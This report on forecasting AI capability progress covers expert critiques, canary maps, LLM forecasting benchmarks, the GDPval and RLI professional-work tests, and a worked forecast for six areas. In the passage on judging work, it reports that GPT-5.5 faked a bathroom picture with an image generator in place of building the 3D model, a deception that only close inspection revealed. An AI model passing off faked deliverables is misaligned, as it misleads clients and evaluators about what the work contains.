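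Models had overcome four of the eight weaknesses, and three clearly remained. A forecaster who expected every weakness on these lists to last would have been right about half the time. The sample includes only weaknesses with a suitable later test, and some of the tests match the original weakness only loosely. For instance, Marcus was writing about inference from text, but the test here uses pictures.

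The four weaknesses that models overcame all involve tasks whose answers a program can check quickly and for which developers can generate or collect many practice problems. The other weaknesses involve tasks that are harder to practise. It takes months or years to find out whether a scientific forecast was right. People have to write the questions about pictures and the marking lists for them, and a desktop workflow can be long and expensive to run even when a program grades it. In this sample, the verifier's law would therefore have separated the weaknesses that models overcame from the rest better than the severity of the critics' language did. But the law dates from 2025, after much of the progress in mathematics and programming, so it is an explanation after the fact and not a successful forecast.

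Marcus has two reasonable defences. Most of his headings describe deep learning "thus far", so he was assessing the methods of 2018, not predicting the scores of 2026. He also argued for combining deep learning with other techniques, and today's systems often run programs and search the web. If these tools are responsible for much of the progress, he may have been right about the limits of networks on their own. That matters for science, but he would still have misled a reader who wanted to know whether AI would soon be good at mathematics.

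His paper also discusses a possible remedy that turned out to be important. Some researchers had proposed training networks to predict the next frame of a video, which could be done without labeled data. Marcus considered this useful but doubted that it would solve the problems he had listed. Pretraining applies the same idea to text by training networks to predict the next word. Forecasting how long a weakness will last requires judging how well the proposed remedies will work, as well as identifying the weakness correctly.

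### Predicting which skill will unlock others

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, including computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers, and collected 40 limitations of deep learning. Cremer and Whittlestone used these limitations to forecast the order of capabilities in a chapter that first appeared in 2021.

In their method, researchers first restate each limitation as a milestone, so that "networks can't do mathematics" becomes "networks can do mathematics". Experts then draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would help with the second. Finally, the researchers look for "canaries", which are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only path to something important. Progress on a canary is a warning that several other abilities may soon follow.

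Cremer and Whittlestone drew their own example map and picked out three canaries. The first is variable binding, the ability to apply a rule to any item in a given role. Marcus's copying task is a simple case, since the same rule applies to every number. They suggested that variable binding supports grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts and flexible memory. The second is flexible memory, which should let a system keep learning from new experience. The third is the ability to reason about things that aren't visible, such as people's intentions, and this should help with reasoning about causes.

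The first part of the map fits later events fairly well. Models now handle grammar and mathematics, while flexible memory still lags. But without an agreed test for variable binding, nobody can say when models acquired it or whether it came before the other capabilities, so it can't serve as a useful early warning.

The map's prediction that models will learn to reason about hidden things before causes is more doubtful. Claude had to reason about causes to diagnose the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, yet models still do badly on questions about social situations in pictures, many of which depend on things that can't be seen. The map may have the order wrong, or models may be able to reason about intentions in text but not yet in pictures, in which case the map would need separate milestones for the two.

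Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes learn a combined task before its components, so a network may not learn skills in the order that seems logically necessary to an expert.

Cremer and Whittlestone accept that such maps will contain mistakes. They recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because monitoring a false alarm does less harm than missing an important change. That makes sense for a government watching for danger, but it is less helpful to a forecaster who has to rank areas, since a long list of possible breakthroughs doesn't show which will come first.

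### Errors in both directions

Forecasters were too optimistic about some areas and too pessimistic about others. Facebook launched a general personal assistant called M in 2015 and later reduced it to a small set of tasks such as calendar entries. Marcus warned in 2018 that driverless cars might also disappoint after many promises. METR found a slow trend for Tesla's system, which partly supports his warning.

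Critics made the opposite mistake about programming and mathematics. Of the more formal forecasts described earlier, the compute curves were too low for hard mathematics, the ECI backtest was slightly too low overall, and METR's forecast for computer use was close.

This pattern matters because the usual correction can't fix it. Someone who decides that experts always underestimate AI may move every date five years earlier. That would improve the forecasts for mathematics but worsen those for driving, and it wouldn't change the order. In the example at the start of this section, forecaster A could correct every date by subtracting ten years, but no such change would help forecaster B.

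A better correction would be specific to each area, which requires records of past forecasts for that area. François Chollet made a rough forecast of this kind in December 2017, in a remark that Marcus quotes. He thought deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech, where it had succeeded most. Much of the later progress did come elsewhere, in mathematics and programming. Deep learning was weak in both at the time, but it was also weak in robotics. A forecaster could therefore have used the remark to predict which areas would improve less, but not which weak area would improve most.

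### Can language models do better?

Wu and colleagues tested how well six language models could forecast 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. They asked up to four kinds of question about each advance: whether it would happen by a certain date, which of four methods would achieve it, how the model would go about it, and when it would happen.

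The table shows results for events after each model's training data ended. The median date errors all show that the models predicted advances would come later than they did.

| Model | Whether it will happen | Which method will work | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late |
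| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | – |

Models were much better than chance at recognising a promising method but no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. Models that were better at picking the right method also weren't generally better at predicting dates. The rank correlation between accuracy in the third column and accuracy of the dates is −0.14, although this covers only six models, each tested on a somewhat different set of events. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

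The yes-or-no questions are hard partly because the researchers wrote many of them by altering a real finding. One question is whether a method will improve the effect of painkillers in mice in a particular way, and the altered version is whether a method will do so without that effect. A model that can predict where a field is heading may still have little basis for choosing between two claims this detailed.

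Some of the lateness also comes from the choice of events. Suppose 100 advances are each equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years. A well-informed forecaster would give five years as the middle estimate for each. If researchers look back after two years, about 20 will have happened, after an average wait of one year. For those 20, the estimates will seem four years too late on average, although they were sensible. The benchmark similarly takes its dates from advances that had happened by March 2026. A correction that simply moved all the models' dates earlier would therefore go too far.

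People did better than GPT-4o in a smaller comparison on 100 AI-related events, where both had the same evidence. They answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. However, the participants took the test after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o was also the least accurate model at predicting dates in the main test.

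Accuracy varied between fields as well. For dates, the researchers used the score

score = e^(−0.1 · *m*)

where *m* is the error in months. Averaged over the models, the score was 0.48 for AI and 0.20 for chemistry, which correspond to steady errors of about 7 and 16 months. But the models were worse at picking the method in AI (53.4%) than in environmental science (65.4%) or biology (63.5%). One possible reason is that the AI events include records on benchmark leaderboards. Such scores often follow a trend, so a forecaster can estimate when a record will fall without knowing how anyone will achieve it.

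Wu and colleagues also give an example from computer use. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, they asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A simple trend would have come closer. The rise to 83% is a gain of 0.22 in log-odds. Under the assumptions behind METR's computer-use forecast, a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, log-odds rise by 1.8 a year, so the gain should take about six weeks. This is only one question, and forecasts that are too late look worst on questions that resolve quickly.

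Training models specifically for forecasting may help, especially with questions of order. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to judge which research ideas would be more successful, using public leaderboard results as the answers. The small models did as well as frontier models or better. So far this work compares only research ideas in language processing, not capability areas. A similar model could learn to predict which of two areas will improve more in the next year, but it would have far fewer past cases to learn from.

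## Combining the indicators in a worked forecast for six areas

Extrapolating trends has worked best for forecasting so far, as it did with METR's trend for computer use, but a trend alone doesn't show when its rate will change. Facts about training data, checkable answers and spending might help predict such changes, though so far forecasters have mostly used them to explain progress after it happened. A forecaster can start with the trend, then use what is known about training to judge how likely it is to continue.

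### A procedure other people can repeat

1. Choose a test and a standard of success, such as completing every part of an OSWorld 2.0 workflow.
2. Find the best score now and the best score as far back as the same test goes. Convert both to log-odds and work out the gain per year.
3. Give the area +1, 0 or −1 on each of five questions. Does pretraining data cover it well? Can a program check the results quickly? Do gains in other areas carry over to it? Can a model do the work without learning things specific to one workplace? Are developers paying for training in it? A zero means that the answer is mixed or unknown.
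4. Add the five marks. A total of 2 or more is a strong reason to expect progress to continue, −1 to 1 a moderate one, and −2 or less a weak one.
5. Write down an observation that would show the forecast wrong.

The first step matters more than it seems. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) credits Tamay Besiroglu with the example that measuring time horizons on chess would have made computers of the early 1990s seem able to do jobs lasting hours or days.

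The choice of test also matters within an area. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on many tests, and comparing the same two models on each test keeps the time interval fixed.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.12 |
| AutomationBench | Professional | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.16 |
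| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's design tasks | Professional | 47.4% | 50.0% | 0.10 |
| DeepSWE | Software | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 |

Scores on one software test rose about twelve times as much as on the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both tests independently and found a similar rise on Terminal-Bench, from 37% to 56%, but a fall on DeepSWE, from 72% to 68%. A forecast that "software will improve quickly" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which test someone picks afterwards.

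The evidence behind the five marks is strongest for training data, because Kim and colleagues trained models on text selected to match certain tests and saw clear gains only on those tests. Experiments on small open models support the marks for checkability and transfer, but they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

The workplace mark is based on a few results from games and on arguments like Ho's. He points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them themselves, partly because a reply often depends on an earlier conversation or on preferences that the model hasn't been given.

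The mark for spending is mostly judgement, since companies rarely publish what they spend on each area. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, but a total for the whole industry doesn't show which areas received more. Weighting the five marks equally is also a judgement.

### Professional work: 85% on one test, 6% on another

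*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of office work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and a task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

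Claude Opus 4.1 led in September 2025 with 47.6%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since moved to a second version of the benchmark, with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on this version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain can't be converted to log-odds without the starting score.

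*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the model's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's files. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

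The best automation rate was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) dates this result to July 2026 but gives it as 16.1%.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on RLI, a gap of 4.4 in log-odds. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say RLI scores are low because the projects take people longer and because models are generally weaker at images, sound and video than at text. GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, such as a price quote in a spreadsheet, while RLI asks for work such as a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations.

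Later results give little support to the explanation based on project length. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they took a professional, success did not fall as the time rose. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore can't summarise this area, although it works well for software.

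Scores on the two tests have improved at similar rates despite their very different levels. GDPval scores rose by 1.8 in log-odds in seven months and RLI scores by 2.0 in nine, or about 3.1 and 2.7 a year. In the comments on Ho's essay, one reader expected benchmarks that track economic value more closely to improve more slowly. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates. These figures fit Kwa's prediction better, but they come from only two benchmarks.

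The RLI gain also overstates how much the models themselves improved. At launch, each project had a $30 budget and, according to Brand and Burnham, a one-hour limit. The later runs allowed 24 hours, added a second agent to criticise the work, and raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The counts are also small. Of 240 projects, 2.5% is 6 and 15.8% is 38, so chance alone makes the latest rate uncertain by almost five points either way.

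### Who judges the work, and who finds the facts

Professionals agreed with each other on only 71% of GDPval comparisons. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between its judges, but this doesn't prove that RLI's judgements are more reliable. If two judges each accepted a random 3% of projects, they would still agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

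Replacing human judges with a model makes the measured rate much less trustworthy. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

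The same caution applies to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, where a model compares the submissions and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts human experts at about 1000 on this scale. If taken literally, the 866-point gap means odds of about 146 to 1 that the model's work beats the expert's. When human judges made the comparisons, GPT-5.5's odds were less than 6 to 1, even with ties counted as wins. A newer model should do better, but probably not by that much.

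GDPval and RLI also supply all the information a task needs. GDPx, a test released by the research company SemiAnalysis in November 2026, requires the model to find that information. In one assignment, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores in other fields, but SemiAnalysis does not attribute the zeros in law to them.

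A test by Artificial Analysis shows a similar weakness. Its projects scatter the facts across emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the projects. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

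These low scores may not last. The fourteen start-ups that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI companies, so developers can probably buy training data for similar tasks. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional settings. Both points support a positive mark for spending.

Progress from a low starting score can also be gradual. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks. They found that abilities mostly rose continuously over a broad range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden leaps on narrow sets. The study covers only text tasks that language models can attempt, so its findings may not apply to drawings or videos.

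### Open-ended writing

No benchmark tracks the quality of open-ended writing the way RLI tracks freelance projects. GDPval comes closest, since its judges often considered style as well as accuracy. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude matched or outdid professionals on many editing tasks in 2025. Report writing was also among the few early successes on RLI. But these tasks come with a clear brief, so success at them is little evidence about how well models write fiction or essays.

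Demand for freelance writing fell sharply in 2025. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million job posts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Posts for writing fell by 32% that year, compared with 27% for IT and networking and 20% for translation. Writing probably fell more than IT because many clients accept cheap text that is good enough, not because models have become better at writing than at IT. Posts also fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so part of the decline may be due to Upwork itself.

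The indicators for writing are mixed. Training data is plentiful, but no program can check whether a story is good. Transfer is partial, since Yin and colleagues found that training on checkable mathematics improved open-ended responses less than half as much as training on conversation did. Routine business writing should therefore keep improving, but the case for rapid progress in literary writing is weak. The literary forecast would be wrong if, by 2028, readers who weren't told who wrote each story chose models' new stories as often as those of published writers.

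### Robot manipulation

Roboticists usually blame slow progress on a shortage of data. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, but very few recordings that pair what a robot senses with the exact movements of its hand. Collecting such recordings is slow. The reinforcement learning run described earlier produced about 1.6 million answers. If a robot needed two minutes for each attempt, the same number of attempts would take about 53,000 hours, or more than six years for one robot running nonstop. A hundred robots could finish in about three weeks if someone reset the task after every attempt.

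Simulation avoids most of the delay, and a program can check the result. But a model trained in simulation also learns the simulator's errors about friction or how cloth folds.

Recent results suggest that the shortage matters less than it used to, at least for some tasks. In the humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on some tasks after five practice episodes each. The share of Playground's tasks that the best system completes reliably rose from 25% to 43% in three months, a gain of 0.8 in log-odds, or 3.3 a year if it continued at that pace. But the failure at laundry shows that progress on some tasks does not always extend to others.

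### The forecast

The marks in the table follow the order of the five questions: data, checks, transfer, workplace and spending. The software rate comes from SWE-bench Verified, and the computer-use rate from the assumptions behind METR's forecast.

| Area, test and recent best score | Log-odds gained per year | Five marks | Forecast for 2027 to 2029 | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
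| Mathematics with checkable answers (FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6%) | Too near the ceiling | +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 = 5 | Strong case for progress, on harder tests | On a new test that starts near 10%, the best score is below 30% two years later |
| Software engineering (Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.9%) | 1.8 | +1 +1 +1 −1 +1 = 3 | Strong case; published range for a 125-year time horizon: mid-2028 to late 2033 | Best score below 75% at the end of 2027 |
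| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0, 44.3% fully completed) | 1.8 | 0 +1 0 0 +1 = 2 | Strong case for progress | Full completion below 65% at the end of 2027 |
| Professional projects judged by people (RLI, 15.8%) | 2.7 | 0 −1 +1 −1 +1 = 0 | Moderate case; Brand and Burnham expect RLI to saturate after GDPval | Human-judged rate below 30% at the end of 2027 |
| Robot manipulation (humanoid test, 71 of 100) | 3.3 | −1 +1 0 0 0 = 0 | Moderate case for progress | No language model can load the washing machine by the end of 2027 |
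| Learning a new job (EBR-bench, practice adds 2 to 5 of 21 objectives) | No reliable rate | −1 −1 0 −1 0 = −3 | Weak case for fast progress; Patel expects human level in about 2030 to 2035 | Before 2029, an agent does as well as human recruits after three months in the same job |

The thresholds for software, computer use and professional projects all require scores to rise by about 0.8 in log-odds by the end of 2027. This is a small gain, since RLI scores rose by 2.0 in nine months and Terminal-Bench scores rose by 0.84 between two OpenAI models. If scores missed these thresholds, progress would have slowed sharply.

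Software gets a negative workplace mark because knowledge of a particular code base matters so much, as METR found when it compared contractors with regular maintainers. Forecasts that extend time horizons don't account for this. The AI 2027 report used such a forecast to predict a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. Ho argues that missing context and the narrow choice of tasks partly explain why other researchers expect such a system later. The range in the table comes from the refit of METR's data described earlier and depends heavily on the assumed shape of growth.

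Such dates can be off by several months. In May 2025, when the best computer-use system scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, Ho expected scores above 85% by the end of the year. Scores did roughly double, but the best score on the revised version of OSWorld passed 85% between April and August 2026, about half a year later than forecast.

Learning a new job gets low marks almost by definition, since it consists of picking up what one workplace requires. Few records exist of how people do this over months. EBR-bench has only two sets of results, three months apart, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

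### When trend and training point in opposite directions

Software has better training conditions than robot manipulation, but robots have the faster recent trend. The order of the two depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to each kind of evidence:

score = *w* × yearly gain in log-odds + (1 − *w*) × total of the five marks

The weight *w* runs from 0, where only the marks count, to 1, where only the trend counts. The two parts have different units, so the scores are useful only for seeing when the order changes.

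| Weight on the trend | Software | Computer use | Professional projects | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Robots overtake software when the trend gets more than two thirds of the weight. When it gets all the weight, robots and professional projects lead, and software and computer use tie for last.

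A weight near one half seems more reasonable here, because the fastest trends have the weakest support. The robot trend covers only three months, compared with 21 months for the software trend. Part of the RLI gain came from larger budgets and better software around the models. If scores on the robot benchmarks keep rising at this pace for another year, the trend will deserve more weight and robots should probably move up the ranking.

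Changing the weights can't move mathematics below another area or learning a new job above one, because mathematics has the best possible mark on every question and no area scores below learning a new job on any of them. The weights do affect the middle of the list, where professional projects and robots tie at zero. Doubling the weight on checkability puts robots ahead by two, while doubling the weight on data puts them behind by one. The tie also depends on counting simulated practice as a quick check. A forecaster who counts only practice on real robots would lower that mark to zero and rank professional projects above robots.
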